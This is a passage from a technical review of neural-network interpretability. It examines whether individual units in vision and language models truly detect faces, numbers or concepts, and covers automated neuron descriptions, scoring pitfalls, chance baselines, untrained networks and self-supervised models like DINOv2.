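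Even with a better optimiser, two units could have the same visualisation but respond differently to other images. For example, one unit might have an activation of 1 for a certain picture of a spider web and nearly 1 for every other web, while another has an activation of 1 for that picture and nearly 0 for the other webs. If a unit's activations run from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary neural network, no method that knows only the highest and lowest points can guarantee a smaller error. They recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming what a unit does.

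### Are units in larger models easier to interpret?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could use example pictures to predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, and had to choose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The experiment covered 767 units in nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses from participants.

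With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all the models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million pictures. Neither more weights nor more training pictures improved people's accuracy, which was slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, from 2014. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs in every model where the team tried both.

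The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because both new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activations. When the team repeated the test for two models with photographs from around the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. So people could recognise another extreme picture but understood little about the rest of the range.

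All nine models learned from class labels or captions, so the experiment doesn't show whether scale helps when training uses neither. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running the experiment on GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, which is one reason to automate the work.

### Automatic descriptions

Network Dissection was an early method for naming units automatically, but it can choose only from its list of labelled concepts. Later methods, such as MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, use models that connect pictures with text. These two still depend on the pictures that activate a unit most. MILAN writes a caption for the top 15, while CLIP-Dissect compares the top pictures with a long list of words, using a model trained to match pictures with their captions.

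*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that tests each proposed name for a unit before proposing the next. A language model receives a list of names with their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of the proposal, and the unit's average activation for them becomes the new name's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader name that covers the best three. For one unit, the starting list of 1,000 ImageNet classes gave "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search produced "weightlifting". About a quarter of the final names were not on the starting list.

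OpenAI introduced a similar approach for language models in 2023. GPT-4 received the five text excerpts that activated a unit most and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict the unit's activations on new excerpts, a step called simulation. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research group EleutherAI later cut the cost about 150-fold, partly by replacing simulation with detection, in which a model only has to pick out the excerpts that activate the unit.

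These descriptions often sound better than they are. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used GPT-4's descriptions to choose which units to change in order to alter a language model's behaviour. On most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing units at random. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of failed labels for units in a sparse autoencoder. One unit's existing label was "web development", but text written to fit that label didn't activate the unit at all, because it responded to one programming language, Dart. Another unit was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

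A description can also be true but uninformative. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked at 722 units that people had labelled in two language models. Of these, 82% shared a label with at least one other unit, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Some units with the same label may do the same thing, but we can't tell from the label whether they do.

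### Scoring a description

Oikarinen and colleagues use a small example to show how a scoring method can rank the wrong name for a unit above the right one. In the example, the unit is active for pets, and the probe set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Proposed name | Precision: active pictures that fit the name | Hit rate: pictures fitting the name that are active | Overlap |
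|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, the name "animal" fits its top pictures as well as "pet" does, because checking a name only against those pictures measures precision. Testing the name only on new pictures made from it measures something like the hit rate, and "dog" then does as well as "pet". Methods that use an image generator, including *LINE*, therefore tend to favour names that are too narrow.

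Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring methods by deleting labels and by adding wrong ones, and only five methods passed both checks. Ordinary correlation passed, but the form that the OpenAI system made popular did not. To save money, that system tests units on a mixture of top examples and random ones. When the researchers added wrong labels, ordinary correlation fell for more than 99% of units, but correlation on such a mixture fell for only 60%.

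Suppose a unit's name is too broad, and gives the wrong label to one example in 1,000. A test with 25 random examples has only about a 2.5% chance of including a mislabeled one, so it usually can't detect the problem.

*LINE* shows how far two scores can differ for the same unit names. The first, ROC area, measures how well a unit's activation separates generated pictures of the named thing from other pictures. It averaged 0.95 across the paper's six combinations of network and training data. The second is the correlation between a unit's activation and how well each real picture fits the name, and it averaged only about 0.05. On DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, the scores were 0.94 and 0.03.

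Example images and automatic descriptions can both be accurate about one thing a unit responds to and still leave nearly all of its behaviour unexplained. For example, if a named thing appears in one picture in 1,000, and activations follow bell curves of equal width for pictures with and without it, an ROC area of 0.95 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 between the thing's presence and the unit's activation. The name would then account for about 0.5% of the variation in activation.

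Correlations from different papers are hard to compare. CLIP-Dissect's names had an average correlation of about 0.02 in the tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues and 0.24 in those by Bouanani and colleagues. Bouanani and colleagues tested different networks, chose the most active units and calculated the fit differently. A good average score also doesn't show that a network has learned anything, since Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, often got similar scores from trained and untrained language models.

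People can also judge names across the whole range, and the simplest way is to label every picture. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would cost about $600 for one name. A small random sample would cost less, but it may contain no examples of a rare category. Raters also made mistakes about 13% of the time, which is enough for pictures wrongly labelled as matching a rare category to outnumber those labelled correctly.

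Oikarinen and Weng sampled more heavily from images that activated the unit and that an automatic model predicted would show the named thing, then corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling. They also accounted for how likely each rating was to be wrong. These steps cut the cost of their study from about $108,000 to $720. The best descriptions came from their own method, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, fitted to all its activations. It did better than newer methods that use language models. Because they developed both the method and the test, an independent comparison would be welcome, but the result fits the other evidence that a unit's top-activating images are not enough to show what it responds to.

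### Testing a name

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) propose a sensible ranking of the evidence for a description of a unit. The evidence is weak if the description has only been shown to fit a few selected examples. It is better if the description correctly predicts which new examples activate the unit and which don't. The strongest evidence includes near misses and counterexamples, such as a spider without a web.

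A researcher should test a unit's name on examples that weren't used to choose it, drawn from the whole range of activations and preferably from more than one collection. Whoever labels the examples shouldn't know the unit's activations. If the researcher samples some parts of the range more heavily, they should weight the results to correct for this.

For example, suppose a researcher has 100,000 pictures and labels a sample of 100 from the top 1% of activations and 100 from the rest. The named category appears in 80 pictures in the first sample and 2 in the second. Scaled up to the whole collection, that is about 800 members of the category above the threshold and 1,980 below it. The precision is 80%, but the hit rate is only about 29%.

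An estimate based on two pictures is very uncertain, so the researcher should also collect members of the category without looking at their activations and count how many do not activate the unit. Gale and colleagues could find the 72 Monarchs with an activation of exactly 0 because they started from the butterfly labels. A list of top pictures would have reached those Monarchs only after including every picture that activated the unit.

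## Could chance or an untrained network explain the selectivity?

A unit can score well for a category without having learned anything about it. In a layer with many units, one may match the category by luck. The architecture may also produce units that prefer the category before training, because random filters already respond differently to different kinds of picture. Luck matters for small probe sets but can't explain the 2012 face units. Untrained networks contain units with real preferences, although these preferences often disappear when the pictures change.

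### The best of many noise units

Suppose a layer contains only noise units, whose activations have nothing to do with what a picture shows. Each has an expected ROC area of 0.5, but on a finite probe set some will score higher and some lower. With $P$ pictures of the category and $N$ other pictures, the standard deviation of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+N+1}{12PN}}$$

When $N$ is very large, this is close to $1/\sqrt{12P}$, so what matters is how many pictures of the category there are. (Each of them lands at a random position in the ranking of the other pictures, and the ROC area is the average of those $P$ positions.)

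Coates and colleagues' K-means network had 150,000 second-layer units. The best of 150,000 independent noise units typically scores about 4.4 standard deviations above 0.5:

| Pictures of the category | Other pictures | Standard deviation | Best of 150,000 noise units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Very many | 0.091 | 0.87 |
| 50 | Very many | 0.041 | 0.68 |
| 500 | Very many | 0.013 | 0.56 |
| 13,026 | 23,974 | 0.003 | 0.51 |

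(With only ten pictures the scores don't follow a bell curve, so the first row uses their exact distribution.)

The last row has the same numbers of faces and distractors as Le and colleagues' test set for faces. They reported accuracy instead of the ROC area, and luck raises the best unit's accuracy even less. Always answering "no" gives 64.8% accuracy, and a threshold improves on that only if more faces than distractors lie above it. Because distractors outnumber faces, even the best of 150,000 noise units would classify only about 20 more of the 37,000 pictures correctly, a gain of about 0.05 percentage points. The face unit's accuracy was 81.7%.

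Testing more categories raises the best score expected by chance, but only slowly. If a researcher tested 1,000 categories with 50 pictures each, the best of the 150 million scores would be about 0.73 by chance.

These figures assume that the units and the pictures are independent. Units in a real layer often resemble each other, so there are fewer separate chances of a lucky score. Similar pictures make a lucky score more likely. Fifty frames from five videos may provide little more information than five pictures, and a noise unit could then score far above 0.68.

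Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, measured the effect of chance in four language models. They took up to 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, and chose 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. They scored every unit in a layer by how well its sign, positive or negative, separated those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. A sign has only two values, so the ROC area reduces to $(1+h-f)/2$, where $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. For each unit, they counted whichever sign worked better as the "yes".

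The best unit for a concept scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, depending on the model. Nalagatla and colleagues repeated the search for 100 random sets of 50 tokens. The 95th percentile of the best scores was between 0.63 and 0.65, so this range is a much better baseline than 0.5. Pure noise gives a similar 95th percentile of 0.65 for 4,000 independent units that are each positive half of the time.

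Luck therefore can't explain the scores for real concepts. But random tokens usually have nothing in common, whereas the names of animals are all nouns and may be similar in length or frequency. A unit could score above this baseline by responding to one of those properties. Random nouns matched to the animal names in length and frequency would be a harder test.

### Choosing and testing on different pictures

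Circular analysis, or "double dipping", means selecting something because of a pattern in the data and then testing for that pattern in the same data. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, so they split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons then seem to have become more active. But some neurons were in the quiet group only because their first measurement happened to be low, and their second would probably have been higher even without the treatment.

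The same thing happens when a researcher picks the best unit and reports the score used to select it. Choosing the unit on one half of the pictures and testing it on the other half avoids this. Suppose there are 100 pictures of faces and very many of other things. A search through 150,000 noise units using 50 of the faces will find one with an ROC area of about 0.68. On the other 50 faces, that unit's expected score is 0.5, and it has only a 5% chance of exceeding 0.57. The number of units searched doesn't affect this second test, because it involves only one unit.

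Even a truly selective unit will usually score a little lower on the second half, because the search tends to pick units whose first-half scores were raised by chance. The second score is therefore the one to report.

If there are too few pictures to split, the researcher can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search many times. The best score with the real labels should be higher than nearly all the best scores with shuffled labels. Unlike the formula, this method accounts for how much the units resemble each other.

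Neither method corrects for flaws that affect the whole collection. If all the faces have plain backgrounds and the other pictures don't, a unit that responds to plain backgrounds will score well on both halves, and higher than it would with shuffled labels. Detecting this requires a second collection, with different faces and different examples of everything else.

### Face units before any training

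Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, tested an untrained AlexNet with random weights. They showed it greyscale pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, 200 of each, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other classes (P < 0.001).

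Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units in the last convolutional layer passed, with a standard deviation of 63. Baek and colleagues counted each filter at each position as a separate unit, which gives 43,264 units, so about 0.6% passed. If the units had no preferences, fewer than 22 would pass by chance. Most of the 250 must therefore have had a real preference for these pictures of faces.

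A random network can produce such preferences because the layer's average input already differs between categories. Let $\delta$ be the average input for faces minus the average input for other pictures. The weighted sum of a unit with weights $w$ is higher for faces by $w\cdot\delta$ on average. With random weights, this difference is as likely to be positive as negative, and it is almost never exactly zero. So before the ReLU, about half of the units prefer faces to some extent, and a few prefer them strongly.

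A statistically significant preference can be small. With 200 pictures in each class, a unit reaches P < 0.001 if its ROC area is about 0.60. If its activations follow bell curves of equal width, 57% of the faces and 43% of the other pictures would then exceed the best threshold. With 20,000 pictures in each class, an ROC area of 0.51 would be enough. Significance shows that the average response to these faces is probably higher than the average response to these other pictures, but not that the difference is large, that training caused it, or that it would persist with other pictures. The face-selective units may well have far exceeded this minimum, but the number of units that passed the test doesn't show whether they did.

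Baek and colleagues also found that the face-selective units responded less to scrambled faces, and to pictures that kept the texture of a face without its layout, than to intact faces. The units responded more to new faces than to other things, both in photographs from other collections and in computer-generated images. A classifier using 465 face-selective units from one network detected faces nearly as well as one using the whole layer. The team trained and tested these classifiers on pictures they had not used to select the units, so double dipping doesn't explain the result.

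Untrained networks had units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as well as for faces. Classes whose pictures clustered more tightly in the layer's activations tended to have more selective units, with a correlation of 0.59. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, a follow-up from the same research group, reports units selective for objects such as monitors, beds and chairs.

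Training with labels reduced the number of face-selective units, even when the training pictures included faces as a separate class. But when faces were included, the remaining face-selective units were more selective on average, and a classifier detected faces better from their activations. Someone who only counted the units that pass a test could therefore wrongly conclude that this training had destroyed face selectivity.

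### Do the preferences survive a change of pictures?

Three later studies tested untrained networks on separate collections, and in all three the selectivity failed to carry over reliably.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, compared an untrained AlexNet with one trained without labels. They looked for units in layer fc6 that were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. In the untrained network, 14.6% of units counted as selective, compared with 35.7% in the trained one. The average t value, which measures how clearly a unit separates the categories, was 6.6 in the untrained network and 13.4 in the trained one. Only the trained network's units kept their preferences when both networks were shown a second set of images, in colour and with a wider range of objects.

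Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found the same with ResNet-50, a newer design. They selected face and scene units with one set of pictures and tested them with two others, one in colour on white backgrounds and one in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. Units from the last stage of eight networks trained without labels stayed selective in both tests, but units from the earlier stages of those networks and from the untrained network did not.

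*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) tested 20 untrained networks with four designs. At a strict threshold of t > 7, none had selective units for all three categories (faces, bodies and scenes). Some units passed at t > 3, but their selectivity did not consistently carry over to new pictures. The paper concludes that training is essential and presents this as contradicting earlier claims.

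The difference in thresholds explains part of the contradiction. A threshold of t > 7 is much stricter than the one Baek and colleagues used, so it should yield fewer units. The failures on new pictures are harder to reconcile with Baek and colleagues' success on new faces. These results may differ because the new collections in the 2021 study contained only faces. A unit that responded weakly to the original hands, horns, flowers and chairs could pass that test and still respond strongly to other objects. The later studies replaced both the faces and the non-face pictures.

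Untrained networks therefore probably contain units that prefer faces to a particular set of other things, but there is little evidence that any units prefer faces to things in general. Janini and Cichy and Dipani and Ratan Murty averaged the responses of all the selected units, which could have hidden a few that do. Testing each unit separately on the second collection would show whether any still preferred faces.

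### Number units

A similar dispute concerns number. In 2019 Nasr and colleagues showed dot patterns to a network trained with labels to classify objects. They reported that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer were selective for number, each responding most to a particular number of dots.

Kim and colleagues then found number-selective units in untrained networks. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) describes how these units arise from earlier ones whose activation either rises or falls with the number of dots. If one unit's activation rises quickly and levels off, while another's stays level and then falls, their sum is highest at an intermediate number of dots. The untrained networks could also compare two numbers even when the size or total area of the dots suggested the wrong answer.

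Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that Nasr and colleagues found number-selective units because they tested too few images. Nasr and colleagues had used 336 images, seven for each combination of 16 numbers and three styles of pattern, such as dots of random size or dots with a fixed total area. A unit counted as number-selective if the number of dots significantly affected its activation (P < 0.01) and neither the style nor the interaction between style and number did.

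Zhang and Wu found that, with seven images per combination, 12.8% of the units in an untrained network passed, a higher share than in the trained one. In the trained network, the share fell to about 2% when they used 20 images per combination and to zero when they used 80. The share also fell rapidly in the untrained network. Zhang and Wu conclude that the small sample produced the original result.

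However, chance alone doesn't explain these figures. If the units' activations had nothing to do with the dots, about 1% of units would pass however many images were used, because the test for number has a false-positive rate of 1%. The measured share was about ten times that with few images and below it with many. The units probably respond to both number and style. If nearly all of them do, tests with few images will sometimes detect the effect of number and miss the effect of style, while tests with many images will detect both.

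Zhang and Wu also trained a network with labels to recognise the number of dots. In that network, 68.4% of the units passed the test with few images and about 60% still passed with 100 images per combination, so the larger test can detect number units when they exist. These units had limits, since the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size than in training.

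Other evidence suggests that the untrained units respond to something simpler than number. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that the preferred numbers of units in an untrained network clustered at the two ends of the range, and that a third of the selective units preferred an image with no dots. If a unit's activation rises with the number of dots, the test will record a preference for the largest number shown.

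Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, compared an untrained AlexNet with one trained on labelled photographs:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Number-selective units | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Average selectivity index of those units | 0.569 | 0.948 |
| Accuracy at choosing the image with more dots | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy at comparing proportions when the counts conflict | 49.9% | 60.6% |

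Guessing would give 50% in the last two rows. In the last row, each image mixes white and black dots, and the task is to choose the image with the larger proportion of white. In a conflict, the correct image has fewer white dots than the other. For example, the correct image might have four white dots out of six, and the other six out of twelve. The untrained network did no better than guessing, although it was almost as good as the trained one at comparing numbers.

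Training therefore made the number-selective units fewer and sharper, as it had for face units. It also improved the network's performance on a task, an improvement that the simpler test would not have shown. Both accuracies come from a classifier that uses the whole layer, so they don't show what the selective units contribute. Cho and colleagues also examined the directions in which a layer's activations change with number and with proportion. Training moved these directions further apart, with or without labels. Training on structured artificial images had a similar effect, so some of the effect of training doesn't depend on photographs.

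### Separating learned from inherited selectivity

The most basic control is to run the same search on the same network before training, with the same pictures and the same measure. In the Google experiment, the best unit before training reached 67.0% accuracy on faces, classifying about 800 more pictures correctly than always answering "no" would. That is far more than expected by chance, but it accounts for only a small part of the trained unit's result. The control should also compare how selective the units are on new pictures, because the number of selective units can fall while selectivity improves.

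Untrained networks can be made in different ways. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, an early report of the face study, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights of a trained AlexNet. This destroys the learned filters but keeps the sizes of the weights, which come from training. The 2021 study drew new random weights instead. Martin's experiments with word lists had shown that larger starting weights can produce more selective units before training. In the face study, though, varying the spread of the weights between 5% and 200% of its usual value made little difference.

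Finding the same preference in several trained networks is not enough to show that they learned it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looked for dimensions, or patterns of response to pictures, that recur across networks. Untrained networks shared dimensions with each other far more than chance would predict. Trained networks with more widely shared dimensions tended to be better at predicting activity in a visual area of the brain (a correlation of 0.74), but untrained networks showed almost no such relationship (0.06).

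Researchers can also follow individual units through training, as *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* did in a network that learned to recognise numbers. Some units responded to number before that training and kept the same preferred number afterwards. The trained network didn't need these units to recognise numbers. Removing all of them left its accuracy at 99.7%, while removing all the other units in the layer reduced it to 25%.

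Comparing a network before and after training shows whether training matters, but not whether the training pictures have to include the category. Testing that requires removing the category from the pictures. When Le and colleagues removed faces, the best face unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet with labels on 500 ImageNet classes that contained no recognisable faces. This training made the network's face-selective units less selective than they had been with random weights, and a classifier that used them became worse at detecting faces.

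## Do modern self-supervised vision models have such units, and how much depends on their training images?

Modern self-supervised models contain units that prefer faces, scenes, written words or broad groups of animals, and these preferences are much stronger than in an untrained network. But judging by the reported scores, few of these units would be good detectors. It is also hard to tell how much of the selectivity comes from the training method, because people chose and framed nearly all the pictures these models learn from.

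### Two ways to train without labels

Contrastive learning, the crop-matching method whose loss appeared earlier, repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of pictures and make two altered versions of each, for example by cropping at random and shifting the colours.
2. Run every version through the network to get a list of numbers for each.
3. Adjust the connections so that lists from the same picture become more alike and lists from different pictures become less alike.

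Barlow Twins, a close relative, compares units instead of pictures. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, across the batch, between unit $i$'s activation for the first version of each picture and unit $j$'s activation for the second. Training minimises

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first term makes each unit respond alike to both versions, and the second keeps units from duplicating each other. If a set of output units satisfies both terms perfectly, so does every rotation of it, because uncorrelated activations of equal variance stay uncorrelated when rotated. The face and wheel units in the earlier example would therefore have the same loss before and after their rotation. So this loss doesn't favor output units that respond only to faces, and any such preference in an earlier layer has to come from something else, such as the ReLU.

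Self-distillation, the method behind Meta's DINO models, uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher:

1. Give the teacher a large crop of a picture and the student a different crop, often a much smaller one.
2. Convert each copy's output into probabilities over thousands of nameless classes.
3. Adjust the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.
4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

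For one pair of crops, the student's loss is

$$-\sum_k p_{\text{teacher}}(k)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(k)$$

where $k$ runs over the nameless classes. Both copies could make this loss very small by putting every picture in the same class, so DINO also adjusts the teacher's outputs to keep the classes in balance. The result is something like clustering, with the network inventing its own classes as it goes. However, researchers usually examine an earlier layer, and a few further learned layers separate its units from those classes.

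### The early self-supervised networks

Network Dissection, which uses a low cut-off of 0.04 for calling a unit a detector, provided the first broad comparison with supervised training. Zhou, Bau and Torralba's *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* gives the counts for two supervised AlexNets, each with 256 units in its last convolutional layer. In that layer, the network trained on ImageNet's object classes had 49 object detectors covering 21 kinds of object. The network trained to recognise scenes had 81, covering 40 kinds.

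Bau and colleagues report that the self-supervised AlexNets had many texture units but few object units, and that all of them matched far fewer concepts than the supervised networks. The self-supervised tasks included putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in place, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, putting frames in order, tracking a moving patch, and colouring grey pictures.

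The units that formed seem to suit the networks' training tasks. Zhou and colleagues found some object detectors in the network that predicted sounds, a task that recognising cars and people could help with. The jigsaw and colouring networks had units for heads. The colouring network received only grey pictures, and almost none of its units matched a colour. Even the better object matches were weak. The sound network's best car unit had an overlap of 0.063, about half that of the poor bus detectors that Gale and colleagues examined.

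This comparison is weak evidence that units need labels to become selective for objects. Classifiers did much worse with the self-supervised networks' activations than with the supervised networks', so the self-supervised networks had learned less about objects overall. A unit can also become selective for an object without a label for that object. The scene network was trained without labels for objects such as beds and cars, yet it developed more object detectors than the network trained on object labels, probably because recognising a bedroom involves recognising the things in it.

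### Units for faces, bodies, scenes and words

Contrastive training gave better results. Prince and colleagues trained an AlexNet with Barlow Twins on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, without the labels. They then searched it for category-selective units, using pictures that neuroscientists use to locate category-selective areas in the brain. The set has 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, written characters and objects, and 144 scrambled pictures.

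A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other groups, after a correction for the number of units tested. The same procedure identified units selective for bodies, scenes and words. Every layer contained some selective units, and in deeper layers they tended to be more strongly selective and to make up a larger share of the layer.

The 35.7% share in layer fc6 is weak evidence of how well each unit separates its category from the others. With 288 pictures in each group, a unit can pass with an ROC area below 0.6 against every other group. If the layer's average t value of 13.4 compares two groups of 288 and the activations follow bell curves of equal width, the typical ROC area is about 0.79. The best threshold would then select 71% of the category's pictures and 29% of the others. If one picture in a hundred belonged to the category,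 the precision would be about 2%. So the typical unit clearly prefers its category but detects it poorly, though the best units may do much better.

Prince and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't depend on statistical significance. A unit passed if its average activation for one category was at least twice its average for each of the others, which corresponds to a mean selectivity of at least one third. This rule was slightly stricter than the first in some layers and more lenient in others, but the units selected by the two rules had very similar average responses to new pictures.

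Only the trained network's units kept their preferences on the new pictures, which were a fairly demanding test. There were 80 pictures from each category, and the objects were of many kinds, whereas those in the first set were all cars or guitars. A unit that had only learned to ignore cars and guitars would probably have lost its preference on the new pictures.

An AlexNet trained with another contrastive method also had units for all four categories, though fewer for bodies. An ordinary AlexNet trained on ImageNet's labels had units for all four as well. This kind of selectivity therefore doesn't require labels, but the experiment doesn't show that training without them is better at producing it.

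### Where the units differ from the brain

A test with four or five categories can't show how a face unit responds to other categories. Janini and Cichy (2025), in *Brain-Aligned Category-Selective Features from Contrastive Learning*, collected 5,152 pictures covering 40 conditions from earlier brain-imaging studies. They measured the average response to each condition in the face and place areas of 16 people and in the face and scene units of a ResNet-50. The network was trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, the contrastive method that Wang and colleagues modified.

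Across the 40 conditions, the average responses of the network's units correlated with those of the matching brain areas at 0.75 for faces and 0.92 for places. The face units preferred animals and curved textures, as the brain's face area does. The scene units preferred large objects and straight-edged textures, as the place area does. Because the correlations compare averages over many units with averages over many brain cells, they don't show that any single unit behaves like the area as a whole.

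The failures are more informative:

| Test | Brain area | Network's units |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon faces against objects | Prefers the faces | No preference for the faces |
| Objects that look like faces against other objects | Prefers the face-like objects | Prefer the face-like objects |
| An empty room against the same surfaces rearranged | Prefers the intact room | No preference for the intact room |
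| Changing the category against changing the size | Category has the larger effect | Size has the larger effect |

The face units' failure with cartoons suggests that they depend on more than outlines, perhaps the shading or texture of skin and fur. The scene units seem to respond to the parts of a room regardless of how they fit together.

The size result matters most to anyone who wants to use such a unit as a detector. Janini and Cichy showed pictures at 224 by 224 pixels and at 75 by 75. If the smaller size changes a unit's activation more than replacing a face with an object does, a threshold that works for large faces may miss small ones. Size had this large an effect even though SimCLR's random crops vary the size of objects widely during training. The crop-matching task makes the network's outputs similar for large and small versions of a picture, but it doesn't require every earlier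 unit to be invariant.

### Illusory faces and patterns in noise

People see faces in clouds, sockets and the fronts of cars, a tendency called pareidolia. The face units in the SimCLR network also have a higher average response to face-like objects (second row of the table), as does the brain's face area. A response above the threshold to such an object is a false alarm if the unit is meant to detect real faces, but correct if it represents the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. We can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the average response, because it doesn't show how many face-like objects exceed the threshold.

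In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026), several vision models made a related error in their answers, classifying illusory faces as human where people saw animals or cartoons. A model can make this error without having a face unit, but the result suggests that a probe set for human faces should include animal faces, cartoons and face-like objects among the distractors, because a unit could distinguish human faces well from cars and guitars but much less well from these.

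*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for something different. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and compute a list of numbers, called activations, for each one. Lin and colleagues gave several of these models white noise, in which every pixel is random and neighbouring patches have nothing in common. The activations along some directions still formed smooth patterns across the picture, such as waves. These patterns were faint in the original DINO and strong in its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

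These patterns also make up a large part of the response to ordinary photographs. In the medium-sized DINOv2 model, 8% of the directions account for 53% of the variation between patches, and in the DINOv3 model of the same size, 2% account for 65%. The patterns make it harder to use groups of similar patches to separate an object from its surroundings. On one collection of photographs, this method with DINOv2 located an object correctly in 47.7% of pictures, and in 65.4% after Lin and colleagues scaled the patterns down.

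The cause appears to be an extra training task. DINO only matches whole crops, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 also hide some patches and train the student to predict the teacher's output for them. When Lin and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the same data, the patterns stayed strong up to the last layer only with a task of this kind. This makes sense, because filling in a hidden patch requires learning what is likely to be there.

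The noise experiment shows that part of a patch's activation may have nothing to do with what the patch contains. A unit that shares in such a pattern could cross its threshold because of where a patch lies in the picture. Researchers can easily check for this by adding noise pictures to the probe set and moving the same object to different positions. The experiment didn't measure face units, so it gives no estimate of how often they respond to something other than a face.

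### DINOv2 against a supervised model

Nalagatla and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison of single units, applying their sign test to two vision transformers as well as to language models. One was DINOv2, and the other was a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet's labels. Both have 12 layers and summarise a picture in 768 numbers, each counted here as one unit. The team tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, from which it took 12 broad categories.

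The score is again $(1+h-f)/2$, using whichever sign works better. In the last layer, DINOv2 had a unit that scored above 0.70 for 9 of the 12 categories, and the supervised model had one for 11.

Some categories have very few pictures, so those counts should be compared with what chance would produce. The third column below gives the score that the best of 768 noise units would typically reach, assuming the units are independent and each is positive for half of the pictures.

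| Category | Pictures | Best of 768 noise units | DINOv2 | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 11 | 0.74 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| Cats | 13 | 0.72 | 0.780 | 0.807 |
| Primates | 18 | 0.69 | 0.819 | 0.808 |
| Vehicles | 33 | 0.65 | 0.667 | 0.737 |
| Food | 46 | 0.63 | 0.697 | 0.679 |
| Dogs | 118 | 0.58 | 0.666 | 0.758 |

The tally of 9 against 11 is a poor summary of the results because a fixed mark of 0.70 is too easy for rare categories and too strict for common ones. With only 13 cats, noise alone would usually produce a unit that passes. DINOv2's flower unit is no better than chance would produce, while its dog unit counts as a failure despite being well above chance.

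The cat scores of 0.780 and 0.807 are also too close to rank the models, because getting one more cat right raises a unit's score by 0.038, more than the difference between them. Across all 12 categories, the best units average 0.73 in DINOv2 and 0.76 in the supervised model, and DINOv2 is ahead for primates, furniture and food. The largest gap is for dogs. ImageNet has well over a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so the supervised model's training put unusual emphasis on dogs.

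The models differ more in how many good units they have. For primates, 30 units in DINOv2 scored above 0.70, compared with 107 in the supervised model. For insects, the counts were 6 and 36. Nalagatla and colleagues also combined the signs of 50 units to distinguish animals from everything else, with an ROC area of 0.831 for DINOv2 and 0.977 for the supervised model. A classifier that could weight all the units reached 0.931 for DINOv2 and 0.978 for the supervised model. If these figures come from the same task, as they appear to, 50 units hold almost all the useful information in the supervised model but noticeably less of it in DINOv2, where it is spread across more units.

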